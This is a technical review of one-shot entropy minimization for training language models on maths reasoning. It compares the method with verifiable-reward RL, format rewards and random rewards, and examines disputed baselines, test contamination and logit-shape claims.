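The format reward produced 80% of the gain on MATH500 and two thirds of the gain in the average score. Both runs included the entropy-raising term, which can improve scores by itself. Without that term, the average scores were 27.6% and 32.6%, and the format reward again produced two thirds of the gain.

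How much one-shot RLVR improves on the format reward depends on the choice of problem. Training on the shortened problem, "Calculate ∛2048", gave an average of 30.0%, less than a point above the format reward. Two of the weaker problems in Wang and colleagues' comparison gave 64.0% on MATH500, slightly below the format reward. The full wind-pressure problem gave considerably better results, so format doesn't explain all of the improvement from one-shot RLVR.

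Most of the accuracy gain in one-shot RLVR also coincided with a rise in boxed answers. In the first 60 steps, the share of MATH500 responses with a boxed answer rose from 59.6% to 97.4%, and accuracy rose from 36.0% to 69.8%. By step 1,860, accuracy had gained another 4.2 points, although the share of boxed answers had slipped to 94.2%.

If every correct answer was in a box, about 60% of boxed answers were correct before training and 72% at step 60. Boxing 97.4% of the answers at the original 60% accuracy would have given a score of about 59%. By this estimate, about 23 of the first 34 points gained came from finishing more answers and the other 11 from higher accuracy. The estimate probably overstates the effect of format, because the problems a model fails to finish tend to be harder.

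The untrained model usually failed to reach the correct answer, which is a more serious problem than omitting the box. Wang and colleagues had another language model, QwQ-32B, judge whether each response contained the correct answer anywhere. It accepted 35.8% of the untrained model's responses, almost the same as the standard grader's 36.0%, so a more lenient grader would not have helped.

Format could explain why updates in opposite directions both help. Raising entropy may help a model leave a repetitive loop, while lowering entropy on answers that end properly may make such endings more likely. Wang and colleagues suspect that format accounts for the gains in their entropy-only runs, but leave a rigorous test to future work. Reduced repetition can't explain much of the gain in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, because that model rarely repeats itself. Raising entropy took it to 47.8% on MATH500,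 compared with 45.8% for one-shot RLVR.

### Rewards that carry no information

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards that had little or nothing to do with the correct answer. The model started at 49.4% on MATH500 and trained for 300 steps:

| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH500 | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 | 78.5 |
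| The untrained model's most common answer | 27.1 | 76.5 |
| The correct answer, with one training problem | 26.0 | 75.4 |
| A wrong answer that the untrained model favoured | 24.1 | 73.5 |
| Chance, with a probability of 50% | 21.4 | 70.8 |
| Any boxed answer | 13.8 | 63.2 |

The result for random rewards is the strangest, because GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward. A random reward therefore gives every answer an expected advantage of zero, and the updates should cancel out on average. Shao and colleagues argue that GRPO's clipping rule keeps them from cancelling. The rule limits the relative change in a token's probability, which leaves more room for tokens that are already likely. With a limit of 20%, for example, clipping takes effect when a token at 50% rises above 60%, or when a token at 1% rises above 1.2%.

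When Shao and colleagues removed clipping, random rewards gave no reliable improvement over 650 steps, though individual runs still rose or fell depending on the seed. Random updates can therefore occasionally produce a high score, which is a reason to be wary of the best of 16 EM runs. But chance alone can't explain the peak in Gao and colleagues' training curve, which covers 16 seeds.

Shao and colleagues also found that, before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B writes Python code in 65% of its MATH500 answers, although it cannot run the code and has to predict the output itself. It gets 60.9% of those answers right and 28.0% of the others. Training with random or wrong-answer rewards raises the share of answers with code to about 90% or more. On average over the different rewards, 58.3% of the net gain came from problems where the model switched from ordinary language to code.

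A simple prompt can bring out the same habit. Making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score from 49.4% to 64.4% without any training. The same opening lowered the score of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which doesn't use code on these problems by default, from 36.8% to 15.2%.

EM could strengthen the habit too. If the model chooses code 65% of the time, sharpening that choice would make code more frequent. Counting the answers that contain Python before and after EM would show whether this happens. But more code probably wouldn't fully explain EM's final score of 78.8%, since forcing the model to use code only brought its score to 64.4%.

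Researchers disagree about why random rewards work. In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) argue that clipping bias supplies no meaningful learning signal. They find that clipping lowers entropy under random rewards, which makes this training an indirect form of entropy minimization, but they conclude that lower entropy alone doesn't improve performance. They also report gains from random rewards in QwQ and Llama models, although Shao and colleagues mostly found none in Llama. According to Chen and colleagues, Oertell and colleagues (2025) found no consistent benefit from random rewards and sometimes a loss. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) offers another explanation, that such training activates memorized answers to the test problems.

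The finding that lower entropy isn't sufficient is relevant to EM but doesn't refute it. Under random rewards, entropy falls as a by-product of clipping over a long run of reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues lower it directly, in ten steps on one prompt. The two procedures could therefore change the model in different ways.

### Disputed scores for the untrained models

Some of the reported gains may exist only because the untrained models' scores were understated. In the blog post *Incorrect baseline evaluations call into question recent LLM-RL claims*, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning for reasoning, including those by Wang and colleagues and by Shao and colleagues, and three on confidence rewards. They argue that most of the papers reported scores for the untrained models that were too low, and that in several cases the trained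 model scored lower than the untrained one does when evaluated properly.

*Spurious Rewards* reports that the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B scores 49% on MATH500, but a reproducibility study by Hochlehnert and colleagues reports 64.3%, and two other papers report 63.6% and 64.8%. Measured against 64.3%, the random-reward model's gain shrinks from 21.4 points to 6.5, and the format-reward model scores about a point below the untrained one.

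A commenter on the post pointed out that this compares an untrained model in one set-up with trained models in another. If the better set-up added 15 points to every score, the gains would stay the same. Chandak and colleagues agreed that testing all the models in one set-up would be ideal, but said that, as far as they knew, the papers had not released their trained models. The commenter concluded only that the papers provide too little evidence to be confident in their claims.

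This weaker conclusion seems right, but a uniform increase of 15 points is unlikely. It would put Shao and colleagues' best model at 93.5%, and a better prompt or answer format helps a model less if it already finishes its answers. The true gains probably lie between the published figures and those that Chandak and colleagues' comparison implies.

Chandak and colleagues argue more broadly that training should at least beat careful prompting. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up post from Shao and colleagues' project, reports that an irrelevant prompt raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH500 score by 19.4 points over the default prompt. Since a change of wording can raise scores this much, a low starting score is weak evidence that a model can't do the mathematics.

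### How far this explains one-shot EM

The dispute also applies to Gao and colleagues' results, because their untrained model scored 53.0% on MATH500. If 64.3% is a fairer starting point, EM's gain on this test is 14.5 points, not 25.8, and the other 11.3 points come from the evaluation set-up.

Two rough estimates of the format effect are similar. In Shao and colleagues' experiment, the format reward added 13.8 points. The other estimate assumes that the 20% of responses that end in repetition all score zero. The overall score of 53.0% then implies about 66% accuracy on the rest, and finishing the repetitive responses with that accuracy would add 13.3 points. Even if all of them became correct, the score would reach only 73.0%, compared with EM's 78.8%.

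Format therefore probably accounts for about half of the reported gain on MATH500, but is unlikely to account for all of it unless many other answers also failed because of their format. The 78.8% score probably comes from an unusually good run, so the part of the gain not explained by format would be smaller in a typical run.

But format isn't the only thing that can improve without better reasoning. The table compares scores for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH500 from several set-ups:

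| Method | Changes the weights? | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raising entropy, wind-pressure problem | Yes | 51.0 | 57.2 |
| Format reward | Yes | 49.4 | 63.2 |
| Instruction to use Python | No | 49.4 | 64.4 |
| Random reward | Yes | 49.4 | 70.8 |
| Wind-pressure problem as a worked example | No | 51.0 | 75.4 |
| One-shot EM | Yes | 53.0 | 78.8 |
| One-shot RLVR, wind-pressure problem | Yes | 51.0 | 79.2 |

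The strongest alternative to EM is putting a worked example in the prompt. The example uses the same problem as EM and needs no answer key, since the model wrote the solution itself. With it, the model averaged 48.9% over MATH500, Minerva Math and OlympiadBench, compared with 51.3% after EM, so a user could get most of EM's benefit on these three tests from the example alone. On AMC23, the model reached only 48.4% with the example, compared with 70.3% after EM. Part of that gap comes from the different evaluation set-ups, but EM's gain there was still twice as large.

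EM also does more than reduce sampling noise. If it only made the model pick its most probable tokens more often, the untrained model with greedy decoding should score as well as the trained one. But on MATH500, Minerva Math and OlympiadBench, the untrained model scores almost the same with greedy decoding, as evaluated by Wang and colleagues, as it does with sampling, as evaluated by Gao and colleagues. EM must therefore change which tokens rank first, although the change could still mainly affect how answers end.

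The logic and coding results don't rule out a format effect. After EM, the model's score on the knights-and-knaves puzzles rose from 1.0% to 17.4%. The final score is not far above the 12.5% that guessing would give with three characters, so much of the increase could come from giving readable answers. The coding score on MBPP rose from 48.9% to 65.1%, which is harder to attribute to guessing because the code has to pass tests. But a grader can reject a correct program if the model adds stray text or keeps writing after the program ends. Gao and colleagues' benchmark table gives only final scores, not the number of complete answers or usable programs.

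The strongest sign that EM repairs something basic is that it had little effect on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has already learned to finish its answers. One-shot EM changed this model's mean over the six tests from 50.3% to 49.8%, though its mean on the four maths tests alone rose by about 1.4 points. The format explanation predicts this result, but instruction tuning may also have already brought out most of the reasoning ability that EM would otherwise have uncovered.

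### A control that would decide the question

A decisive experiment would repair the format first and then apply EM. Researchers could fine-tune Qwen2.5-Math-7B on its own completed answers, ignoring whether they are correct, until nearly all of its test answers end in a box. They would then train copies of both the repaired model and the original on the wind-pressure problem, using three versions of the loss:

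- The EM loss, which lowers entropy.
- The same loss with its sign reversed, which raises entropy.
- The same loss with a random sign at each token position, which gives updates without a consistent direction.

Every run would use the same learning rate and number of steps. Researchers would check that the three versions move the weights by similar amounts, and report the mean over 16 seeds at a step chosen in advance. If EM improves the original model but not the repaired one, its benefit comes mostly from better formatting. If all three versions improve the repaired model equally, lower entropy isn't the cause. EM would have to beat the other two on the repaired model to show that lowering entropy has a benefit of its own.

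The researchers should also compare each model's accuracy before and after training, counting only the test problems to which it gave a complete answer before training. A gain on those problems would mean that more of its finished answers were correct. The whole experiment would take 96 training runs, less than 1% of the number Gao and colleagues carried out.

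## Tests on other models and on a model without contaminated data

One-shot EM raised the six-test mean of Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 21.9 points, but no other model in Gao and colleagues' paper gained even a third as much. They also tried Qwen2.5-7B (Alibaba's general base model), Meta's LLaMA-3.1-8B, the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and SimpleRL-Zoo, which another team had already trained by reinforcement learning:

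| Starting model | Mean before | Mean after one-shot EM | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 29.2 | 51.1 | +21.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37.3 | 42.9 | +5.6 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 32.0 | 33.1 | +1.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 50.3 | 49.8 | −0.5 |
| SimpleRL-Zoo | 49.3 | 44.5 | −4.8 |

Gao and colleagues describe these as peak scores, so typical results may be lower. If the table lists the best of 16 runs with a standard deviation of only 1 point, the average Llama run would have finished slightly below its starting score.

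The paper doesn't specify whether each model trained on its own problem. The variance rule would normally pick different ones, since a problem that one model solves half the time may be very easy or nearly impossible for another. The paper also doesn't mention tuning the learning rate or the number of steps for each model. Ten large steps may work for Qwen2.5-Math-7B but be too much for a model that needs less change.

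### Gains and losses on individual tests

Llama's small average gain comes from AMC23, where its score rose from 25.6% to 37.8%, or about five more problems solved. The mean of the other five tests fell by about 1.1 points. On MATH500, its score fell from 49.0% to 42.6%, or about 32 fewer problems solved. That drop is far too large to come from sampling at test time, because avg@8 on 500 problems has a standard error of less than a point.

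The Llama model may have been the instruction-tuned version rather than the base model. Its 49.0% on MATH500 is close to the 49.6% that *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* reports for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. If it was instruction-tuned, Gao and colleagues' paper contains no evidence about base models outside the Qwen family.

For the other two models that EM didn't help, the maths scores changed as follows:

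| Model | MATH500 | Minerva Math | OlympiadBench | AMC23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 77.0 → 76.4 | 37.1 → 36.4 | 37.9 → 39.3 | 51.9 → 54.1 |
| SimpleRL-Zoo | 76.8 → 73.0 | 30.9 → 24.6 | 39.4 → 35.3 | 55.3 → 45.9 |

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gained 0.6 points on average over these four tests, so the fall in its six-test mean must come from the logic puzzles and the coding tasks. SimpleRL-Zoo scored lower on every maths test.

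These scores contradict the paper's claim that EM "consistently boosts inference accuracy across all models" on the four maths tests. Llama and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct both got worse on MATH500, and the paper itself reports SimpleRL-Zoo's decline two paragraphs later.

The averages in the text also differ from those in the six-test table. In the text, Llama goes from 23.6% to 24.3%, Qwen2.5-7B from 29.6% to 37.3%, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 43.1% to 44.5% and SimpleRL-Zoo from 44.1% to 39.1%. These figures don't match the averages of the four maths scores either, which for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for example, are 51.0% before EM and 51.6% after. The text's figures could be averages over five tests if the models scored between about 11% and 23% on a fifth test. Gao and colleagues probably removed a hard test and forgot to recalculate the averages. The 37.3% figure is especially confusing because it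 is Qwen2.5-7B's average after EM in the text but before EM in the six-test table.

### Whether a stronger model gains more

Gao and colleagues conclude that the "intrinsic reasoning strength" of the starting model limits what EM can achieve, which would explain Llama's small gain. But gains did not rise with starting scores. Qwen2.5-Math-7B had the lowest starting mean of the five models and gained the most, while the two models with the highest starting means got worse.

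The claim could still be right if "intrinsic strength" means ability that the starting score doesn't reveal. Qwen2.5-Math-7B has had a lot of mathematical pretraining and, as the control experiments suggest, loses many points by not finishing its answers. On this reading, the gain depends on the gap between what a model can do and what it normally does. SimpleRL-Zoo and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct have little gap left, and Llama may never have had much hidden ability. But this version of the claim is hard to test, because any model that fails to improve can be said to have no hidden ability. Testing it would require a separate measure of ability before training, such as how often at least one of 64 sampled answers is correct.

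### EM before and after reinforcement learning

SimpleRL-Zoo's decline raises the question of whether EM and reinforcement learning can be usefully combined. Gao and colleagues tested both orders, with 16 seeds each, and tracked the average score on the four maths tests. The average fell steadily when they applied EM after reinforcement learning, but rose when they applied reinforcement learning after EM.

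They think this happens because reinforcement learning distorts a model's token probabilities, and EM then makes the distortion worse by locking the model into a narrow set of overconfident answers. They connect this to the "alignment tax", the loss of general ability that can come with training a model to behave as people want. If EM comes first, they argue, reinforcement learning can refine the answers without reducing their variety or accuracy. They compare this order to the usual practice of fine-tuning on worked examples before reinforcement learning.

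The drop in performance under EM is fairly convincing because it agrees with the SimpleRL-Zoo result, but it doesn't establish the explanation. A model that has finished reinforcement learning has already made most of the easy gains, so almost any further large update could make it worse. Applying updates of the same size in random directions to the same model would show whether EM is particularly harmful.

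The rise when EM comes first is less informative, because reinforcement learning normally raises scores anyway. Gao and colleagues plot the EM-trained model's progress during reinforcement learning, but they don't describe a comparison with the same reinforcement learning without EM. It's therefore unclear whether starting with EM raises the final score, saves training steps, or makes no difference.

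EM could even have slowed the reinforcement learning down. GRPO learns only from groups that contain both correct and wrong answers. If a model solves a problem half the time, the chance that all eight answers in a group are correct or all are wrong is less than 1%. If EM raises the success rate to 95%, that chance rises to 66%. The scores still rose, so the answers must have stayed varied enough, at least on some problems.

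### Training on many prompts

Agarwal and colleagues trained on far more data. They sampled four answers to each of 35,000 maths prompts from NuminaMath and 25,000 coding prompts. One pass through the maths prompts alone uses 140,000 answers, over 200 times as many as a one-shot EM run. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which also gave Gao and colleagues their best results, on the maths prompts and Eurus-2-7B-SFT on the coding prompts.

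They report that EM-RL, which uses negative entropy as the reward, performed about as well as GRPO and RLOO (another reinforcement-learning algorithm) trained on the same prompts with labels. It did better on AMC, Minerva Math and the coding test LeetCode. EM-FT, which uses the same kind of direct loss as one-shot EM, also beat GRPO and RLOO on Minerva Math and LeetCode. These results support Gao and colleagues' general finding that, on this model, lowering entropy can compete with training on checked answers.

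Agarwal and colleagues also found that EM converges on large datasets, whereas one-shot EM peaks at about step 10 and then declines. Differences in set-up could explain this. Their learning rate is 20 times lower, a small KL penalty keeps the model near its starting point, and they use a validation set to decide when to stop the reinforcement-learning runs early. If they use that set to measure accuracy, they need known answers, so the procedure isn't completely free of labels.

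Their loss and token-level reward also sum the entropy over an answer's tokens instead of averaging it. If two answers each have a mean entropy of 0.3, but one has 200 tokens and the other has 400, the totals are 60 and 120. The reward therefore favours short answers as well as confident ones, which could help a model that tends to write overly long answers. One-shot EM uses the mean, so it doesn't favour short answers in this way.

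EM improved Llama-3.1-8B less than Qwen2.5, and Agarwal and colleagues suggest that Llama may be less capable at these maths tasks. They found no improvement when they tried EM on predicting an individual's values, which Qwen2.5 struggles to do without labelled training. Confidence is a poor guide to correctness on such a task, so there is no reason to expect that strengthening the model's existing preferences would help.

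### Instruction-tuned models

*Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* covers the widest range of models. Its RENT method, which rewards low mean entropy, improved all six instruction-tuned models that Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues tested. The table gives mean scores over five tests: GSM8K (grade-school word problems), MATH500, 83 AMC problems, AIME 2024 and GPQA. It also includes a control with only a format reward.

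| Model | Before | Format reward | RENT | Gain from RENT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 15.2 | 17.0 | 20.6 | 5.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 36.8 | 40.6 | 43.2 | 6.4 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 36.3 | 37.9 | 39.6 | 3.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct | 47.7 | 49.9 | 52.1 | 4.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 50.2 | 52.8 | 57.7 | 7.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 53.1 | 57.7 | 60.1 | 7.1 |

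RENT beat the format reward in 25 of the 30 combinations of model and test. But the format reward alone produced between a third and two thirds of the average gain, even though instruction tuning had already taught these models to answer questions. Random rewards did equally well on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with a mean of 52.8%.

The paper mentions near-zero starting scores for the two Qwen maths models, but they don't appear in this table. The instruction-tuned versions start at 74.4% and 83.4% on MATH500. The near-zero scores may come from the base models or an earlier evaluation, but the gains in the table are much smaller than those scores suggest.

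Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which both teams tested, gives the most useful comparison between RENT and one-shot EM. RENT raised the model's MATH500 score from 76.2% to 82.3%, while one-shot EM lowered it from 77.0% to 76.4%. RENT's gain shows that training on confidence can still improve a model after instruction tuning.

A likely reason for the difference is that RENT trains models on the test questions. Only GSM8K has separate training problems, and there five of the six models gained only 0.2 to 1.1 points. Three of those five did slightly worse than with the format reward. Several had little room to improve, but Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct started at 74.5% and still gained only 0.3 points.

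Mistral-7B-Instruct is the only model that RENT clearly helped on new problems. Its GSM8K score rose from 38.1% to 49.2%, compared with 39.3% for the format reward. The gain is well outside sampling error for 1,319 problems, and it can't be explained by something specific to Qwen models or by better answer formatting. But the paper's standard deviations measure variation across repeated sampling of answers, so they don't show whether another training run would reach the same score.

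Prabhudesai and colleagues also compared RENT with other unsupervised rewards on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. RENT averaged 57.7%, while TTRL, which rewards agreement with the majority answer, averaged 55.9%. RENT's lead comes entirely from AIME, where it scored 27.0% against TTRL's 17.2%, a difference of three problems out of 30. On the other benchmarks, TTRL averaged about 0.1 points higher. Entropy may therefore have no special advantage over other measures of a model's confidence.

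### Test contamination

Most of the large gains have been on Qwen models, and their pretraining data may explain why. Test contamination occurs when a model's training data contain test problems, with or without their solutions. The MATH problems have been online since 2021, and people have copied them into forums, teaching material and other datasets. A model trained on the same problem many times may recall the solution instead of working it out.

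Contamination could inflate the gain from EM as well as the starting score. Suppose a model has memorized the solution to a test problem but starts reciting it in only 40% of its attempts. In the other 60% it generates various other approaches, which succeed 30% of the time, so its expected score is 58%. If training makes the most likely opening more frequent, and the recitation rate rises to 80%, the score becomes 86%. On a new problem, with no memorized solution, the model would still score 30%.

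Contamination would matter less for the comparison between EM and RLVR, because both methods start from the same pretrained model and both could make recall more reliable. It would mainly weaken the claim that either method improves reasoning.

The evidence about Qwen so far is indirect. Shao and colleagues found that random rewards greatly improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B but mostly did not improve Llama, and *Spurious Rewards Paradox* attributes such gains to memorized answers. The smaller effects of EM on Llama fit this explanation, but they also fit Agarwal and colleagues' explanation that Llama is weaker at mathematics. Training on more mathematics probably both makes a model better at it and exposes the model to more of the tests.

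Researchers can check for contamination more directly by showing a model the first half of a test problem to see whether it reproduces the rest word for word, or by changing the numbers in a problem to see whether accuracy falls. They can also avoid contamination by using problems written after the model's release, such as those from AIME 2025, held in February 2025, five months after Alibaba released Qwen2.5. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so its results would be noisy, but testing on several recent competitions together could settle whether one-shot EM helps Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics it can't have seen.

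### The decontaminated 7-billion-parameter model

For the 2026 version of their paper, Gao and colleagues pretrained their own 7-billion-parameter model on "strictly decontaminated data". The abstract reports that one-shot EM still brought substantial gains.

Decontamination usually means searching the training data for text that also appears in the tests. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a common procedure that originated with GPT-3. Software finds matching sequences of 8 to 13 consecutive words or tokens, called n-grams, and cuts them out. It discards a document if the cuts split it more than ten times. To preserve common phrases, it ignores any sequence that occurs more than 10,000 times in the training data.

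This catches copies but can miss paraphrases. For example, the wind-pressure problem could be reworded as "Wind pressure on a sail is jointly proportional to the sail's area and the cube of the wind speed," which shares no eight consecutive words with the original. It would also miss translations and versions with new numbers. How much a "strict" procedure removes therefore depends on how it searches and which tests it covers, and the abstract of *One-shot Entropy Minimization for Language Model Reasoning* describes neither.

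The conference page has only the abstract, and the full paper does not appear to be public. The abstract gives no benchmark scores, number of seeds or details of the training data, and it doesn't compare the size of the gains with those from reinforcement learning. Readers therefore can't tell how large the "substantial" gains are, or whether they come from a typical run or the best of many.

If the decontamination worked and the gains hold up, they would show that EM can raise the scores of a model that hasn't memorized the tests. This is the strongest answer to the contamination objection. Few teams could run such a test, because pretraining a model of this size on a trillion tokens would take over half a million times as much computation as a one-shot EM run.

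However, the experiment doesn't address the format objection, because a newly pretrained base model will probably leave many answers unfinished, as Qwen's base models do. The experiment needs the same controls, including a format reward and a score for the base model with a carefully chosen prompt.

Testing a single clean model also can't show how much of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's gain comes from contamination, because the rest of the two models' training data differs too. That would require a second model pretrained on the clean model's data plus the test problems. If EM improved both models by about the same amount, contamination would contribute little. If it improved the contaminated one much more, recall would account for the difference. Using smaller models would reduce the compute needed for this comparison, provided they could solve enough of the problems to benefit from EM.

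The only published test of one-shot EM on a model released in 2026 appears to be the one on Gao and colleagues' own model. The Qwen2.5 models date from 2024, and many newer open models have gone through extensive reinforcement learning before release. In that respect they resemble SimpleRL-Zoo more than Qwen2.5-Math-7B, so EM might well make them worse.

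## What the training changes in the model, and why that could help

Ten steps of EM greatly improve Qwen2.5-Math-7B but help most other models very little. Gao and colleagues attribute the gain to a change in the shape of the model's token distributions. They support this explanation by measuring the raw logits and testing how trained models respond to temperature.

### The logits shift

Gao and colleagues compared four versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B: the base model, one trained with EM, one trained with reinforcement learning, and one trained with EM and then reinforcement learning. Each version wrote 20 answers to prompts from NuminaMath. For each version, they pooled the logits from all its answers into one list z and computed the skewness:

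skewness = (1/n) Σ ((z(i) − μ) / σ)³,

where μ is the mean of the n logits and σ is their standard deviation. Skewness is positive when a list has a long tail of high values.

EM raised the skewness of the model's logits, and reinforcement learning lowered it. In the version trained with both, reinforcement learning reduced it from 1.54 to 1.47. Gao and colleagues (2025) call this change the logits shift. They write that a shift to the right gives the model more candidate tokens and makes it more capable, while a shift to the left harms it. They take the shift as evidence that EM shapes the model's distribution and is not really a way of learning.

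But the skewness of pooled logits doesn't measure confidence. Adding a constant to every logit at one position leaves the probabilities there unchanged, yet it can change the skewness of the whole list. Doubling every logit makes the model much more certain and leaves the skewness as it was. Two positions and a vocabulary of three tokens are enough to show both effects:

| Change | Logits at position 1 | Logits at position 2 | Pooled skewness | Top token's probability |
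|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3, 0, 0 | 3, 0, 0 | 0.71 | 0.909 |
| Add 6 to every logit at position 2 | 3, 0, 0 | 9, 6, 6 | 0.05 | 0.909 |
| Double every logit | 6, 0, 0 | 6, 0, 0 | 0.71 | 0.995 |

Skewness also depends little on the tokens the model uses. If it is calculated over the whole vocabulary of about 150,000 tokens at each position, a top token ten standard deviations above the mean adds 10³/150,000, or about 0.007. The fall from 1.54 to 1.47 therefore probably comes from the thousands of tokens the model almost never picks. Each version of the model also wrote its own answers, so some of the difference may come from the texts rather than the training.

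The claim about more candidate tokens seems inconsistent with the loss, which minimizes entropy. Perplexity, the effective number of candidates at a position, falls whenever entropy falls. For example, a drop in entropy from 0.69 to 0.22 lowers perplexity from 2 to about 1.25. The abstract of *One-shot Entropy Minimization for Language Model Reasoning* instead describes the shift as amplifying high-probability tokens and suppressing the low-probability tail, which fits lower entropy.

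A shift to the left doesn't look harmful either. In the same paper, reinforcement learning lowered the skewness of the EM-trained model and raised its test scores.

### Evaluation temperature

Gao and colleagues evaluated trained models at a range of sampling temperatures, with 16 seeds. The average score of models trained with entropy minimization on the four maths tests fell consistently as the temperature rose, whereas models trained with reinforcement learning often did better at higher temperatures.

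Gao and colleagues suggest that entropy minimization puts most of the probability on good tokens that already ranked high, so greedy decoding works well and a higher temperature only adds mistakes. They argue that reinforcement learning moves correct tokens from the tail of the distribution to the middle, where the model needs a higher temperature to pick them.

We would expect the EM result from any model whose top tokens are mostly good. It doesn't show that EM sharpened the distributions, because sharpening should make a model less sensitive to temperature. Raising the temperature from 1 to 1.5 cuts the probability of a token with one competitor from 90% to 81%, but only from 99% to about 96%. To test for sharpening, researchers would need to check whether the trained model's accuracy falls less steeply than the untrained model's as temperature rises.

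The explanation of why a higher temperature helps models trained with reinforcement learning is doubtful. Wang and colleagues found large gains on MATH500 when they scored their RLVR models with greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, so the better tokens must often have ranked first. A higher temperature may help these models for another reason, such as breaking up repetitive answers.

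Whatever their cause, the opposite trends mean that evaluating the methods at a low temperature favours EM, while evaluating them at a high temperature favours reinforcement learning.

### Sharpening towards likely answers

*Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) asks how a model can improve by training on its own output, since such training can't create new information. The paper attributes the improvement to models often being better at judging answers than at producing them. A model can easily compute the probability of a finished answer, but finding its most probable answer is NP-hard in the worst case, so no known method does it efficiently for every model.

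Sharpening here means any process that moves a model towards the answers it rates most highly. The simplest rating is the log-probability of the whole answer. If likely answers are also more often correct, sharpening raises accuracy without teaching the model anything new. This supports Gao and colleagues' view of entropy minimization better than the skewness does, because ten training steps on one algebra problem supply almost no outside information.

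To test the idea, Huang and colleagues sampled up to 50 answers to each question and kept the most probable one. This beat sampling at temperature 1 for every combination of model and task they tried. It also beat greedy decoding on every task for at least one model, though not for every model. Correct answers tended to have higher probabilities than wrong ones.

They found that the method can fail in two ways. A weak model's probabilities are a poor guide to correctness, and the most probable answer is sometimes a short one that skips the reasoning. They also fine-tuned models on their own most probable answers. For Phi-3.5-Mini, a small Microsoft model, this raised accuracy on MATH by 19% relative to greedy decoding, averaged over three seeds at the best checkpoint.

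One-shot EM differs from this in an important way, because it sharpens individual tokens and not whole answers. Suppose a model starts an answer with A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time. After A, the next token is C or D with equal probability. After B, it is C 95% of the time. The table compares sampling each token at a temperature of 0.25 with raising the probability of each whole answer to the fourth power and rescaling:

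| Answer | Original | Sharpen each token | Sharpen whole answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, C | 30% | 42% | 22% |
| A, D | 30% | 42% | 22% |
| B, C | 38% | 16% | 56% |
| B, D | 2% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |

The most probable answer is B followed by C. Sharpening the distribution over whole answers makes this answer more common, but it becomes rarer if each token's distribution is sharpened instead. The direct EM loss would favour A as the first token, because A is already the most probable first token.

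Huang and colleagues prove that greedy decoding always finds the most probable answer if that answer has a probability above one half, because each of its tokens must then also have a probability above one half. Long solutions rarely meet this condition. For example, an answer of 300 tokens, each with a probability of 99%, has a probability of only 5%.

The guarantees for sharpening don't cover one-shot EM, because they assume training on many prompts drawn from the same distribution as the test questions. They also require more samples when the model assigns lower probability to its most probable answers. One-shot EM trains on a single prompt, so the theory makes the gain plausible but doesn't explain why it carries over to other problems.

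### Why greedy answers have to change

Sharpening the token distribution at each position separately would not change which token is most probable. Sampled answers would only become more like the untrained model's greedy answers, so the score of those greedy answers would limit the gain.

In Wang and colleagues' tests, that limit is 51.0% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH500. The EM-trained model scored 78.8%, about 139 problems above the limit.

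The 78.8% result is more than 14 points above the roughly 64% that other researchers measured for the untrained model, though the two teams used different evaluation set-ups. The gap would probably be smaller for a typical entropy minimization run.

It is also possible that some moderate temperature works much better than greedy decoding, for example because it lets the model escape from loops. Results for other base models make a large effect of this kind unlikely. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, compared greedy decoding with sampling at a temperature of 0.6. They also tested power sampling, which uses a random search to approximate the fourth-power sharpening of whole answers:

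| MATH500 score | Greedy | Sampling | Power sampling | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 71.8 | 71.1 | 73.5 | 84.4 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 74.6 | 76.0 | 78.5 | 89.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 46.8 | 46.2 | 49.7 | 59.3 |

Greedy decoding and ordinary sampling scored within 1.4 points of each other for all three models. Power sampling added 2 to 4 points to the ordinary sampling score, whereas reinforcement learning added about 13. On harder AIME problems, power sampling did not consistently improve on ordinary sampling.

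This test used one sampler with a limited search, and Zhang and colleagues note that Karan and Du had earlier found results close to GRPO's on MATH500. Still, sharpening alone didn't produce gains near the 25.8 points that Gao and colleagues report.

So the most probable token must change at some positions. Gao and colleagues mention "token reranking" as something EM and reinforcement learning share, but they describe the logits shift only as probability moving towards tokens that were already likely.

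### How one prompt can change other answers

Rankings can change because every position shares the same weights. A small example shows how one update can reverse a ranking on another problem. Suppose the model chooses between tokens A and B, and A's lead in logits is the dot product of a shared weight vector w and a vector h that represents the text so far. At the start, w = (1, −1). An EM step on the sail problem moves w in the direction of that problem's h, to (1.5, −1):

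| Position | h | A's lead before | A's lead after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sail problem | (1, 0) | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Test problem | (0.6, 0.8) | −0.2 | 0.1 |

The update increases A's lead on the sail problem. It also puts A ahead on the test problem, where B had been ahead. Training on the test problem itself would have increased B's lead instead.

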